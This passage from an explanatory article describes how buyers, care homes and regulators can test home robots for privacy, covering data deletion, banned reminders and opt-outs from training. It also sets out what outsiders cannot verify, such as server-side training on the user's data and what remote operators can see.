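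Test 4 needs a similar precaution. Before she deletes the fact about the parrot, the tester should ask the robot what pet Walter has. If it can't answer then, its failure to answer afterwards won't show that the deletion worked. The test should include indirect questions because a robot may not answer questions about Walter's parrot and still suggest birdseed as a present for him. The tester should send the second data request after the company's promised deadline for deletion.

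In test 5, finding old conversations in the cloud account is a failure only if the tester chose to delete everything when she reset the robot.

A private buyer may not have time for all this. EU buyers who order online can usually return a product within 14 days without giving a reason, but the company has a month to answer a data request. Ana's daughter should send the questions marked "Ask" before she orders. In the first few days, she can plant the facts, forbid a behaviour and try deleting something. If the robot announces a forbidden reminder the next morning, she still has time to return it.

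A care home can test one robot before it orders twenty, and write the pass conditions into its contract. It should repeat the tests after a major software update, because a new model may not apply earlier prohibitions or may calculate new scores. A regulator should buy its test robots in a shop under an ordinary customer's name, so that the company can't give the regulator's requests special treatment.

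Reporting the results separately is better than adding them up, as the 2021 comparison did with its scores, because an excellent data export doesn't make up for a robot that keeps announcing Ana's memory tablets to visitors.

### What outsiders can't verify

A failed test usually reveals a real fault, but a robot can pass every test even if its maker has broken its promises. For example, asking an Alexa speaker a question wouldn't have revealed the transcripts, and a request for data would have revealed them only if Amazon had searched every database and answered fully.

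Whether the company trains its models on the tester's data is even harder to check. If she opts out, the robot behaves the same the next day whether or not the company respects her choice. A few weeks of data from one home change a model trained on data from thousands of homes too little to notice in conversation. She can ask the company to confirm her opt-out in writing, which at least gives a regulator something to compare with the company's records.

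She also can't tell what happens at the operator's end of a remote session. 1X promises to blur people, for instance, but she can't see whether this happens inside the robot or only on the operator's screen. If it happens only on the screen, clear pictures of her have already left the house. The robot's lights also don't show whether an operator is photographing the screen with a phone.

Monitoring the home's internet traffic helps a little. If a robot sends much more data whenever someone speaks while its microphone is supposedly off, something is probably wrong. But encryption hides the contents, and a robot could store sound and send it at night. NEO also has its own 5G connection, so its data needn't pass through the home router.

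Data that a company keeps may also reach people the owner never approved. McGee points out that police or lawyers could demand a home robot's recordings through a search warrant or subpoena, and that intruders could steal them. Testing the robot at home cannot show whether either has happened.

Checking these things requires access to the company's servers, backups and training records. Regulators can often demand that access, and a care home that buys many robots may be able to negotiate an independent audit. A useful audit would follow one test customer's deletion request from the robot to the last backup, then search the training data for her recordings.
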